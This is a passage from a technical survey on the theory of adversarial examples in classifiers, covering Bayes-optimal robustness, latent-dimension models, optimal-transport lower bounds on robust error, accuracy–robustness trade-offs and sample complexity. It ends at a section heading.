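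They measured the damage by the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which is large when an input is improbable for its own class. Their attacker raises this loss but pays a penalty, with weight C, for the size of the perturbation. If the classifier has learned the true mean and covariance, the attack adds

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d

to the loss. A principal direction of the data with variance s contributes (Cs/(Cs − 1))² − 1 to this sum, which grows without limit as s falls towards 1/C. For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when all directions have equal variance. With C = 80,000, the two-feature example gives about 3, almost all of it from the faint feature. Sharing the same total variance equally between the features would give 0.0004.

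The formula does not contain μ because this loss measures how unusual an input looks, not whether the classifier gets it wrong. A low-variance direction in which the classes do not differ adds to the loss but has zero weight in the best classification rule. The theorem therefore identifies the directions that could be dangerous, and the class means determine which of them are. Ilyas and colleagues also show that training against the attacker still recovers the true mean but blends the covariance with the identity matrix. This overstates the noise in low-variance features, so the trained classifier relies on them less.

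Real images have very unequal variances. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), the variances of natural images along their principal directions form a broad distribution that extends below 10⁻⁶. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reports that the adversarial perturbations of trained networks generally did not lie along the high-variance directions of the training data, which is what the model predicts. But directions of intermediate variance each appeared to contribute more than the lowest-variance ones. This is compatible with the model, since a low-variance direction helps an attacker only if the classifier uses it. Neither result shows that low-variance directions contain good evidence about the class, which Ilyas and colleagues tested separately with trained networks.

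### When the classes have different covariances

*A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (Richardson and Weiss, 2021) is the most systematic treatment of how variances relate to fragility. Richardson and Weiss let the two classes have different covariances and work out when the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust. They count an attack as successful if it changes the classifier's prediction.

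Their Theorem 1 is about two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ in every direction and means a distance D apart. If σ is much smaller than D, then for almost all inputs, no perturbation shorter than D/2 changes the optimal classifier's output. This is the shift model with Gaussian noise. The boundary lies midway between the means, and the inputs' distances from it vary by only about σ.

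Theorem 2 uses a more realistic model, in which the images of a class lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A factor analyzer describes one flat patch of such a surface. It generates an input as

x = m + Az + η,

where m is the centre of the patch, z is a short list of standard Gaussian numbers, the matrix A turns these numbers into movement along the patch, and η is noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. A mixture of factor analyzers approximates the whole surface with many patches. Theorem 2 requires the same σ for every patch in both classes, and matrices A that stretch their inputs by the same amounts, though the patches may face different ways. Let D now be the shortest distance between patches of different classes, each extended indefinitely. As σ goes to zero, the optimal classifier withstands every perturbation shorter than D/2, again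 for almost all inputs.

The proof uses the log-likelihood of x under one patch. The main term is the squared distance from x to the patch, divided by −2σ². Another term depends on the patch's overall spread, but it cancels because the equal-variance assumptions make it the same for every patch. When σ is tiny, the squared distance outweighs the other terms, and the rule picks the class with the nearest patch. An input from class + lies almost on its own patch and at least D from every patch of class −. A perturbation changes each of these distances by at most the perturbation's length, so it must have length at least D/2 to reverse their order.

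For mixtures, Richardson and Weiss also assume that the patches within a class are well separated, so that only one matters for any input. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the picture of a continuous surface, on which neighbouring patches meet.

Equal variances put the boundary midway between the classes, but whether that makes the classifier robust depends on how far apart the classes are, and Theorem 2 does not guarantee that D is large. The two-feature example has the required symmetry, since each class is a single patch, a line along the strong feature, with the same noise around it. But the lines are only 0.04 apart, so the guarantee covers perturbations only up to 0.02.

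Unequal variances can put the optimal boundary very close to one of the classes. Lemma 1 concerns two Gaussian classes and the direction in which class 1 varies least. If the variance of class 1 in this direction goes to zero while class 2 keeps some variance in every direction, almost every point of class 1 ends up arbitrarily close to the optimal boundary.

In a one-dimensional example, both classes have mean 0, but class 1 has a standard deviation of 0.01 and class 2 has a standard deviation of 1. Class 1 has the higher density near zero, but its density falls so fast that it drops below that of class 2 at a distance of 0.030. The most accurate classifier therefore answers "class 1" within that distance of zero and "class 2" elsewhere, and it is wrong 1.3% of the time. If the standard deviation of class 1 is 0.001 instead, the error falls to 0.16% and the boundary moves in to 0.0037, so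 the classifier becomes both more accurate and more fragile. Only class 1 is vulnerable to small perturbations, because typical members of class 2 remain far from the boundary.

Theorem 3 extends this to mixtures. If every component of one class has a much broader counterpart in the other, almost every point lies arbitrarily close to the boundary. The broad component can generate few images, as long as it gives a higher density than the narrow components to an input moved slightly outside its original region.

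Richardson and Weiss also give a version for features that take a limited number of values. Suppose one feature has the same value in nearly all images of class 1, while every combination of values has some probability under class 2. Changing that feature by one step then makes a class 1 image almost impossible under class 1, so the optimal classifier switches to class 2.

### Does dimension matter?

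The number of dimensions does not appear in any of these theorems. Richardson and Weiss conclude that high dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for fragility. The one- and two-dimensional examples above show that it is not necessary. To show that it is not sufficient, they use a dataset of 49,152-dimensional images in which each class consists of noisy copies of one face. Fooling the optimal classifier on this dataset requires large, visible changes to the face.

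Tanay and Griffin had reached a similar view by experiment. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, with a little noise added, and trained a linear classifier at each size. The error was 2.7% at both sizes. The perturbation length that made the classifier misclassify 99% of the test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to image width, so the change per pixel stayed about the same.

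Theorem 1 is consistent with the 10,000-coordinate example, in which the best rule was fragile. Both describe the same rule, whose boundary lies 3 from each class centre in that example. The relevant scale in Theorem 1 is σ = 1, the noise in a single direction, so a distance of 3 separates the classes well. The rule is fragile in the example because a perturbation of length 3 is small relative to the whole input, whose length is about σ√d = 100.

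The two comparisons agree when the classes are far apart relative to σ√d. If σ were 0.01 in the same example, the noise would have length 1, and an attacker would have to change a typical input by about 95% of its length. The comparisons disagree when the separation is large relative to σ but small relative to σ√d, a range that widens as the dimension grows. Increasing the dimension does not move the boundary, but it makes the same perturbation smaller relative to the input.

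### Images with a known best classifier

Richardson and Weiss tested the theory on images generated from known densities, so that they could compute the optimal classifier exactly. They split CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling", by one attribute at a time, fitted a mixture of factor analyzers to each group, and generated new images from the two mixtures. They made 12 such face datasets and 3 of MNIST digit pairs, and the optimal classifier was close to 100% accurate on all of them.

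Each dataset had a symmetric and an asymmetric version. In the symmetric version, the noise around every patch had the same small standard deviation, 0.01. In the asymmetric version, each class also had one broad component, a spherical Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 centred near the average image. The attacks had no size limit, and Richardson and Weiss recorded the average ℓ2 length of the successful ones. On the face images, perturbations averaging less than 1.5 were almost invisible, while those averaging about 3 changed the picture noticeably.

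The average attack on the optimal classifier was much shorter in the asymmetric version of each dataset than in the symmetric one: 0.9 versus 3.3 for male/female, 0.8 versus 3.1 for "smiling", and 0.5 versus 3.0 for the digits 0 and 6. The symmetric figures agree with Theorem 2. In the male/female dataset, for example, the average distance from an image to the nearest patch of the other class was 6.2, and half of that is 3.1, close to the measured 3.3.

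They then trained other classifiers on the symmetric datasets, where a robust and accurate rule was known to exist. These were a convolutional network, the standard type of image network at the time, and support vector machines (SVMs), which are trained to find the boundary with the widest margin around the training data. A linear SVM can produce only a flat boundary, while an RBF SVM uses similarity to training examples and can produce a curved one.

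| Symmetric dataset | Optimal classifier | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The network was at least 98% accurate on all 15 datasets, but its boundary was much closer to the images than the optimal one, especially for faces. Training it on up to a million generated images did not make it significantly more robust, nor did making it wider or deeper. On these data, then, the network's fragility comes from how it learns, not from the data distribution. The RBF SVM learned a more robust rule from the same examples.

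The comparison with the RBF SVM has some weaknesses. The SVM was less accurate than the network on most of the face datasets, scoring 86% on brown hair and 92% to 96% on most of the others. Richardson and Weiss also used different attacks. They attacked the network with the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the shortest successful perturbation. On the SVMs and the optimal classifier they mostly used a simpler attack that takes fixed-size steps along the gradient, though they checked some of the results with the stronger method. Even with no limit on perturbation length, the RBF SVM still classified 8% to 26% of the face images correctly, and the averages omit these failed attacks. A better attack might find shorter perturbations.

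Another limitation is that the generated images are blurry, because each patch has only 10 latent dimensions for faces and 6 for digits, and the symmetric version deliberately gives all patches equal noise. One would expect to find faint but reliable features in fine texture, most of which a blurry model leaves out. The optimal classifier for real photographs may therefore be more fragile than the symmetric datasets suggest. However, the generated faces were close enough to real ones that networks trained on them were only about 5 percentage points less accurate on real photographs than networks trained on real data.

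Richardson and Weiss also trained all three kinds of classifier on real images. For five CelebA attributes and ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the network and the linear SVM were again vulnerable and the RBF SVM was more robust. But on CIFAR-10 the RBF SVM was on average 7% less accurate than the network. Nobody knows the optimal classifier for these images, so we can't tell whether the vulnerability comes from a failure of learning or from a real conflict between accuracy and robustness.

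### Data with few latent dimensions

Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, studied a case in which the optimal classifier becomes more robust as the number of pixels grows. A short list z of k latent numbers determines the input. In the simplest version of their Gaussian model,

x = Wz, with z drawn from a Gaussian with mean yμ and independent coordinates of variance 1,

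where y is the label and W is a matrix that spreads the k numbers over d coordinates. The full model also allows an increasing function applied to each coordinate. They look at the boundary risk, which is the robust error minus the standard error.

The key quantity is σ_min(W), the smallest factor by which W stretches any direction of the latent space. The optimal classifier works backwards from x to z, so an ℓ2 perturbation of length ε can move its estimate of z by at most ε/σ_min(W). In the simplest version, the proof gives

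boundary risk ≤ ε / (√(2π) · σ_min(W)).

If every coordinate of x has variance 1 and W stretches all latent directions equally, then σ_min(W) = √(d/k). With k = 10 and ε = 1, the bound is 12.6% for d = 100 and 1.3% for d = 10,000. The extra coordinates only repeat information about the same k numbers, so the standard error does not change with d, but they move the two classes further apart in ℓ2 distance.

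This result depends on how the attacker's budget is measured. The length of a typical input grows like √d, so a fixed ε becomes a smaller fraction of it as d grows. If the budget is instead a fixed fraction of that length, the bound no longer improves with d. The same is true for a fixed ℓ∞ budget, because Javanmard and Mehrabi's condition for the boundary risk to vanish then becomes ε√k → 0. In both cases, a small number of latent dimensions k still helps, but extra pixels do not. Javanmard and Mehrabi cite estimates of about 14 latent dimensions for MNIST's 784 pixels and about 35 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values.

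Javanmard and Mehrabi tested the theory on generated images of the digits 0 and 6, using mixtures of factor analyzers with 1, 10 and 100 latent dimensions. For one sample image from each model, they raised the ℓ2 budget until the optimal classifier failed, at 22.6, 11 and 7 respectively. The trend agrees with the theory, but three images are weak evidence. The budgets are also probably larger than necessary, because the attacks were designed against a separate neural network and then applied to the optimal classifier. Richardson and Weiss attacked the optimal classifier directly for the same pair of digits, with 6 latent dimensions, and needed an average ℓ2 perturbation of only 2.98.

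Having few latent dimensions does not make every classifier robust. Javanmard and Mehrabi give the example of a rule using only the sign of the first coordinate of x, whose boundary risk stays above a positive constant however large d becomes. Accuracy on the data does not guarantee robustness either, for the same reason as when all inputs lie on a line segment. When x = Wz, the optimal rule that Javanmard and Mehrabi analyse ignores movement perpendicular to the k-dimensional surface of the data, but other rules with the same standard error respond to it strongly. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) proves that ordinary training of two-layer neural networks leads to this second kind of rule. As the gap between the number of pixels and the number of latent dimensions grows, these networks remain as accurate on the data but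 become more vulnerable to perturbations that leave the surface.

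## The lowest error possible under attack, and its cost in accuracy

Accuracy alone does not single out a robust rule, so we can instead look for the rule with the lowest robust error. An attacker may force extra errors on every rule, and the most robust rule may also be less accurate on unaltered inputs than the Bayes-optimal classifier. Only the loss of accuracy is a trade-off, because it means no single rule has both the lowest robust error and the highest accuracy.

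### Inputs that the attacker can make identical

Take eight equally likely inputs on a number line. Class − has inputs at 0, 2, 3 and 4, class + has inputs at 5, 8, 9 and 10, and the attacker's budget is 1. The attacker can move the inputs at 4 and 5 to 4.5, where any rule gets one of them wrong. The inputs at 3 and 5 can likewise meet at 4. No other two inputs from opposite classes are within 2 of each other. Both conflicts involve the input at 5, so a rule can get every other input right under attack if it misclassifies that one. A boundary at 6 does this, for a robust error of 1/8, or 12.5%, and no rule can do better.

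But a boundary at 6 misclassifies the input at 5 even without an attack. A boundary at 4.5 classifies all eight inputs correctly, but the attacker can move 4 to 5 and 5 to 4, which makes the robust error 25%. Every rule that classifies all eight correctly has this weakness, because it must label 4 as − and 5 as +. In this example, achieving the lowest robust error therefore reduces accuracy by 12.5 percentage points.

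Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that this kind of counting gives the exact answer for any two equally likely classes. With finitely many inputs, one forms as many pairs as possible of inputs from opposite classes that lie within 2ε of each other, using each input at most once. Every rule must make at least one error on each pair. By König's theorem, a standard result on such pairings, one can remove one input from each pair so that all remaining inputs of opposite classes are more than 2ε apart. A rule can then answer correctly everywhere within ε of each remaining input.

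For general distributions the result is

lowest robust error = ½ (1 − D_ε),

where D_ε is the smallest share of each class that stays unpaired. In the example, three of the four inputs in each class stay unpaired, so D_ε = 3/4 and the formula gives 1/8. D_ε is an optimal transport cost, the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another when moves of up to 2ε are free and longer ones cost 1. At ε = 0 only identical inputs can form a pair, and the formula gives the standard error of the Bayes-optimal classifier. Pydi and Jog, in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, gave a simpler proof. They also showed that the attacker can reduce every rule to guessing exactly when one class can turn into the other without any input moving more than 2ε.

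For the spherical Gaussians of the shift model, with ‖θ‖ = 3 and σ = 1, the best pairing shifts class − by 2ε along θ and pairs the part that then overlaps with class +. For ℓ2 budgets ε up to 3, the lowest robust error is Φ(−(3 − ε)), which the ordinary rule sign(θ·x) achieves. No rule can avoid the fragility in this model, and there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Above a budget of 3, the ordinary rule does worse than always giving the same answer, which is wrong half the time.

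### Where the most accurate and the most robust rules differ

The robust rule matches the ordinary one only in special cases. Bhagoji and colleagues solved the problem for two equally common Gaussian classes with means ±μ, a shared covariance Σ and an attacker limited by any norm. The attacker subtracts a vector z from μ, within the budget, to minimize the Mahalanobis length of y = μ − z. The lowest robust error is Φ(−√(yᵀΣ⁻¹y)), and the linear rule with weights Σ⁻¹y achieves it. If y is a scaled-down copy of μ, as it is for spherical noise and an ℓ2 budget, the robust rule is the ordinary one. Otherwise, the best rule changes with the budget.

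Suppose the coordinates have different shifts and independent noise of standard deviation 1. An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε reduces each shift by ε, or to zero if the shift is smaller than ε. The robust rule therefore gives coordinates with shifts below ε no weight, although they help on unaltered inputs. For example, if one coordinate has a shift of 2 and 10,000 others each have a shift of 0.03, the ordinary rule uses all of them, while the robust rule for a budget of 0.06 uses only the first.

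Unequal variances have a similar effect under an ℓ2 budget. Kumano gives the robust rule's weights as (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ solves

τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = ε.

The rule weights each direction as if its variance were larger by τ, which matters most where the real variance is small. In the two-feature example with ε = 0.05, τ is 0.012 and the faint feature's weight falls from 800 to 1.7. The standard error rises from 4 in a million to 2.2%, and the robust error falls from over 99.99% to 2.8%.

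When the two classes have different variances, the boundary moves towards the broader class. For two Gaussians centred on zero, Pydi and Jog show that the robust boundary m is where the broad density at m + ε equals the narrow density at m − ε. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1, a budget of ε = 0.05 moves the best boundary from 0.030 to 0.080, so an attack cannot push a typical member of the narrow class across it.

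When one class is more common than the other, no single classifier minimizes both the ordinary error and the error under attack, even if the noise is spherical and the same for both classes. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, and the result holds for any training method, amount of data or computing power. In the one-dimensional example with means ±1 and standard deviation 1, suppose class + makes up 90% of the data. An attack of size ε moves the means to ±(1 − ε), which weakens the evidence, so the best rule relies more on the class frequencies. Its boundary is at −ln 9 / (2(1 − ε)), which is −1.10 without an attack and −2.20 at ε = 0.5. The robust rule for ε = 0.5 misclassifies 88% of the rare class even without an attack, compared with 54% for the ordinary rule.

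| Data and budget | Ordinary rule: standard error | Ordinary rule: robust error | Robust rule: standard error | Robust rule: robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical noise, equal classes, ‖θ‖ = 3, ℓ2 budget 1 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| One strong and 10,000 faint coordinates, ℓ∞ budget 0.06 | 0.016% | 92% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Standard deviations 0.01 and 1, budget 0.05 | 1.3% | 53% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
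| Class shares 90% and 10%, budget 0.5 | 7.0% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 9.9% |

The size of the trade-off varies a lot. With the faint coordinates, giving up about two percentage points of accuracy provides almost complete protection. With unequal class shares, the robust rule is hardly better than always answering +, which is wrong 10% of the time with or without an attack.

Adding a third class can also change the best rule abruptly. Dobriban and colleagues show that with three Gaussian classes in a row, with shares of 35%, 30% and 35%, a rule that never predicts the middle class can be more robust than the Bayes-optimal one. If neighbouring centres are 2 apart, the noise has standard deviation 1 and the attacker can move each point by up to 0.5, dropping the middle class reduces the error under attack from 39.9% to 34.7% but raises the error without an attack from 20.5% to 31.6%. The middle class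 is hard to defend because the attacker can push its members out on either side.

### One reliable feature and many faint ones

The best-known argument for an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from Tsipras and colleagues. In their model, the first coordinate equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d coordinates are Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small, so each is only weakly correlated with y. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every coordinate by up to 2η. This is too little to flip the sign of the first coordinate, but enough to shift the mean of the others from ηy to −ηy, which gives them the distribution they would have in the opposite class.

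Some inputs have a reliable coordinate that points to + and faint coordinates that point to −. In unaltered data, these are − inputs whose reliable coordinate is wrong, and they make up a share 1 − p of class −. In attacked data, they are + inputs whose reliable coordinate is correct, and they make up a share p of class +. A classifier cannot distinguish the two cases. To be accurate on unaltered data it has to follow the faint coordinates, which give the wrong answer under attack.

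To turn this into a bound, let a be the rate at which the classifier sides with the reliable coordinate when the two kinds of evidence conflict. Let b be the rate at which it answers against both when they agree. If the standard error is δ, then

δ = (1 − p)a + pb,

robust accuracy ≤ pa + (1 − p)b ≤ δp/(1 − p),

where the last step needs p to be at least ½. With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the reliable coordinate has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, which is exactly what the bound allows at δ = 5%.

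More data cannot remove the conflict between standard and robust accuracy, since the bound applies to every classifier, even one designed with full knowledge of the distribution. But a classifier that ignores the faint coordinates and uses only the reliable feature loses at most 1 − p in standard accuracy. If p = 1, the bound imposes no limit, and one rule achieves perfect standard and robust accuracy. The model's relevance to photographs depends on how often the features that survive an attack indicate the wrong class. People label most photographs correctly without any apparent use of faint pixel patterns, which suggests that p is close to 1 for clear images.

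### The adversarial Bayes classifier

An adversarial Bayes classifier is a rule with the lowest possible robust error for a known distribution. The ordinary Bayes-optimal rule can choose the likelier class at each point separately, but this doesn't work under attack because the answer at one point affects every input within ε of it. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) draws on earlier proofs that at least one adversarial Bayes classifier always exists. Its robust error equals the highest error an attacker could force by first moving the inputs of each class by up to ε, if the classifier then used the ordinary Bayes-optimal rule for the altered distributions.

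In one dimension, if the rule switches from − to + at a point a and the densities are continuous, then

π₊p₊(a + ε) = π₋p₋(a − ε).

The two sides of the equation are the rates at which moving the boundary would lose + inputs and − inputs. At ε = 0, the equation reduces to the ordinary condition that the two classes are equally likely at the boundary.

An adversarial Bayes classifier need not be unique. For two equally common Gaussians with the same variance and a budget of at least half the distance between their means, "always +" and "always −" are both optimal. In another of Frank's examples, class − makes up 10% of the data. It is spread evenly between −¼ and ¼, and class + evenly over the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. With a budget of ⅛, always answering + is optimal, with a robust error of 10%. A rule that answers − between −⅛ and ⅛ has the same robust error, since the attacker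 can push essentially every − input out of that region and no + input into it. But it classifies half of the unaltered − inputs correctly, which reduces the standard error from 10% to 5%. Frank points out that part of an apparent trade-off between robustness and accuracy can therefore come from an unlucky choice among equally robust rules.

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, proved uniqueness for two classes in a related model that penalizes the attacker for moving inputs. Apart from a degenerate case, uniqueness holds when both distributions have densities and each class occupies one connected region. Frank's example does not meet the second condition, because class + lies in two separate pieces.

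Uniqueness also affects training. The number of errors is too hard to minimize directly, so training minimizes a substitute, usually a convex loss such as the logistic loss. Without an attacker, minimizing almost any commonly used convex loss also minimizes the standard error, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Earlier work found that no convex loss guarantees the same for the robust error on every distribution. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) proved that, for data with a density, a convex loss provides this guarantee exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique, ignoring differences that never affect the robust error. For two equally common Gaussian classes on a line with equal variances, the classifier is unique exactly when the attack budget is below half the distance between the means.

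### Costs that remain with unlimited data

The Gaussian results depend on knowing the form of the distribution. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, assume only that the probability of class + varies smoothly across the input space and is rarely close to ½. They measure how far a classifier's robust error exceeds the ordinary Bayes error. Up to a factor of two, this excess equals the classifier's excess error on unperturbed inputs plus the share of inputs within ε of its decision boundary.

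Suppose the probability has smoothness β, where β = 1 roughly means a bounded slope, and let α be larger when fewer inputs have a probability near ½. When αβ < 1, the excess that the best method can guarantee over all such distributions is of order

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

The first term shrinks as the number of training examples n grows. The second remains even if the distribution is known. It does not depend on the dimension d, and if smoothness differs between directions, the least smooth direction determines it. It arises from narrow strips where the more likely class differs from the one on either side. Keeping a strip of width h exposes a region of width about ε to attack, while ignoring it lowers accuracy by about h^(β+1). A robust rule therefore ignores strips narrower than about ε^(1/(β+1)), a threshold that can be much larger than ε.

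Zhang and colleagues also calculate how fast the excess robust error shrinks if a method must keep the best possible rate for standard error. With d = 1, β = 1, α = ½ and a budget of n^(−1/2), it shrinks as n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−3/8). The ratio is n^(1/24), or about 1.8 for a million examples, ignoring constants. The trade-off is mild in this case, and both errors still approach the ordinary Bayes error. These are also worst-case results for data that fill the whole input space, with no empty gap between the classes where a boundary could lie safely.

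Kumano's study of transformers, published in October 2026, shows a trade-off in models that learn from data. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can use labelled examples of a new task to classify a new input without changing their weights. Kumano analysed a simplified, linear version on Gaussian tasks with a common mean and covariance, each randomly rotated. After adversarial training on T tasks, a deep enough model given N unaltered examples of a new task has a robust error within order 1/√T + 1/N of the lowest possible.

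With unlimited tasks and examples, ordinary training leads to the weights Σ⁻¹μ, and adversarial training leads to (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ. These give different rules whenever the directions that separate the classes have at least two different variances. Ordinary training then stays a fixed amount above the lowest possible error under attack. Each rule is the best for its own goal, so adversarial training loses some accuracy on unattacked inputs, and more data cannot recover it.

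Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with standard attention on two-class tasks from image datasets and tested them on classes they had not seen in training.

| Dataset and training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, ordinary | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256, ordinary | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256, adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |

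The gains in robustness are large. The loss of accuracy on Caltech-256 is 3.4 points, about one standard deviation between training runs, so it may partly be chance. The 10-point loss on Tiny ImageNet could come from limited data or imperfect training rather than an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness, since nobody knows the best possible classifiers for these images.

### How far apart real images are

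Given the transport formula, a direct test on real data is to look for images of different classes that lie within 2ε of each other. Yang and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), measured the distances in four standard image datasets and found the classes separated by far more than the usual budgets. If every two classes are at least 2r apart, a rule that gives each input the class of the nearest possible image is both accurate and robust, because an image moved by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other. Yang and colleagues also built neural networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets, to show that networks can represent such rules.

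Bhagoji and colleagues computed the lower bound for class 3 against class 7 in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They took 2,000 training images from each class, marked every pair within 2ε and found the largest set of pairs that shared no image. The classes were so well separated for ℓ∞ budgets that the bounds were uninformative, so they concentrated on ℓ2. Adversarially trained networks had a higher robust error than the bound, and the gap grew with the budget. Adversarial training stopped working beyond a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 limit is below the ℓ2 length of 1.74 that the usual ℓ∞ budget allows. Training failed at a smaller budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets, even though the CIFAR-10 bound reached the level of guessing only at a much larger budget than theirs.

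Pydi and Jog computed similar bounds for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), and found that at large enough budgets no rule can be fully robust, even on the training images. But at the usual budgets the bound is zero, because images of different classes are far enough apart, as Yang and colleagues measured. So the errors that trained networks make at those budgets are not forced by the classes being too close together.

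The evidence is weaker for images outside the datasets. A rule can fit chance features of a finite sample, so the lowest robust error on a sample is on average no higher than the lowest robust error on the full distribution. At ε = 0 the bound is zero for any dataset without identical images in different classes, even if some kinds of photograph are ambiguous. Kim and Kwon's first central limit theorem shows that the lowest robust risk on a sample varies approximately normally around its own average, which may differ from the true value. Their second theorem concerns the true value but requires smoothing the problem first, because unsmoothed transport costs are hard to estimate in high dimension. Bartoldson and colleagues' test with human viewers also suggests some caution, since changes within a budget of 8/255 sometimes brought an image to the boundary that people draw between classes,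 even though no collected image of another class is that close.

Separation also does not guarantee that a training procedure can find the robust rule. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this with a family of artificial distributions. In each one, perturbations smaller than 1 cannot change the signs of certain coordinates, and a fixed function of those signs gives the label. A classifier that uses this function has 100% robust accuracy. The sign of one other coordinate also gives the label, in the same way for every distribution, so a learner easily finds a linear rule with 100% standard accuracy. But the function of the robust coordinates differs between distributions. With a limited sample, which reveals too little of that function, every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51% when averaged over the family.

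## Finite training data and attacks that leave the true label unchanged

A training procedure may see too few examples to find a robust rule, even when one exists and has a simple form. Schmidt and colleagues asked how many more examples robustness requires than accuracy. They used the shift model with Gaussian noise, where θ has length √d and the noise level σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). In this model, a rule that uses the true θ withstands small changes to the input, so the difficulty lies in learning θ.

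### One example for accuracy, about √d for robustness

The learner estimates θ by multiplying each training input by its label and averaging the results. With n examples, each learned weight equals the true one plus an error with standard deviation σ/√n. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a single example is enough for a standard classification error of at most 1%. For ℓ∞ budgets ε from ¼d^(−1/4) to ¼, the same method reaches a robust classification error of 1% when n is at least a constant times ε²√d.

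Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 6 and every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1. After one training example, the error in a typical weight is six times as large as the true weight, yet the rule is 99.7% accurate.

| Training examples | Typical error in each weight | Standard error | Robust error at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.3% | 72% |
| 2 | 4.2 | 0.007% | 31% |
| 5 | 2.7 | below 0.0001% | 0.6% |

The gap arises because the errors in the weights mostly cancel on an ordinary input but not under attack. On an ordinary input, each error multiplies an independent noise value, so the products have random signs and their sum grows only like √d. An attacker who knows the learned weights can choose the sign of every change so that each error adds to the damage. The total damage is then about εdσ/√n, while the average score is d. To keep the damage below the score, n has to exceed roughly ε²σ², and σ²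 grows like √d.

This argument covers only the averaging rule, but Schmidt and colleagues also proved a lower bound for every learning algorithm. They draw θ at random from a standard Gaussian. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is some vector v. Given these examples, the learner's predictive distribution is centred on v for new + inputs and on −v for new − inputs. An attacker who subtracts v from + inputs and adds it to − inputs makes the classes indistinguishable to the learner. The budget allows this if no coordinate of v exceeds ε in magnitude. The largest coordinate is about √(2 ln d) · √(n/(σ² + n)), so the attack works until n is of order ε²√d / log d. The same perturbation defeats every algorithm trained on those examples, which is another reason for attacks to transfer between models.

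The lower bound is weak at moderate dimensions. With σ = 0.6d^(1/4), as in the example, and ε = 0.25, d must be roughly a million or more before the bound rules out robust learning from one training sample.

### Binary inputs

The gap also depends on the distribution of the data. In Schmidt and colleagues' Bernoulli model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the class pattern with probability ½ + τ, where τ is at least of order d^(−1/4). One example is again enough to learn an accurate classifier. With 10,000 coordinates that each match 60% of the time, a rule learned from one example produces a score that is on average about four standard deviations on the correct side of zero.

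Linear rules are still fragile. In this example, changing every coordinate by 0.04 reduces the learned rule's accuracy to chance, and a change of 0.2 does the same to the linear rule with the true weights. When the allowed change is of order τ, a linear rule again needs about √d examples to be robust, up to a logarithmic factor. But the altered inputs contain values such as 0.96, which never occur in the data. A rule that first rounds every value to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness as well.

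Schmidt and colleagues found that a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed for robustness on MNIST, where pixels are nearly black or white. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values.

Their other image experiments agree qualitatively with the Gaussian model. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images of house numbers, standard accuracy levelled off at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified almost all of the attacked training images but only 47% of the attacked test images, compared with about 87% of the unaltered test images. These results show that one family of training methods needs more data for robustness, but other methods may not.

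The extra examples may not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust risk into a part for accuracy and a part for the stability of predictions under perturbation. Only the first depends on labels. In the 10,000-coordinate Gaussian example, the rule learned from one labelled input could label further inputs with 99.7% accuracy, and averaging these newly labelled inputs would remove most of the errors in the weights. Zhai and colleagues also improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by adding unlabelled images to adversarial training.

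### Rates for larger samples

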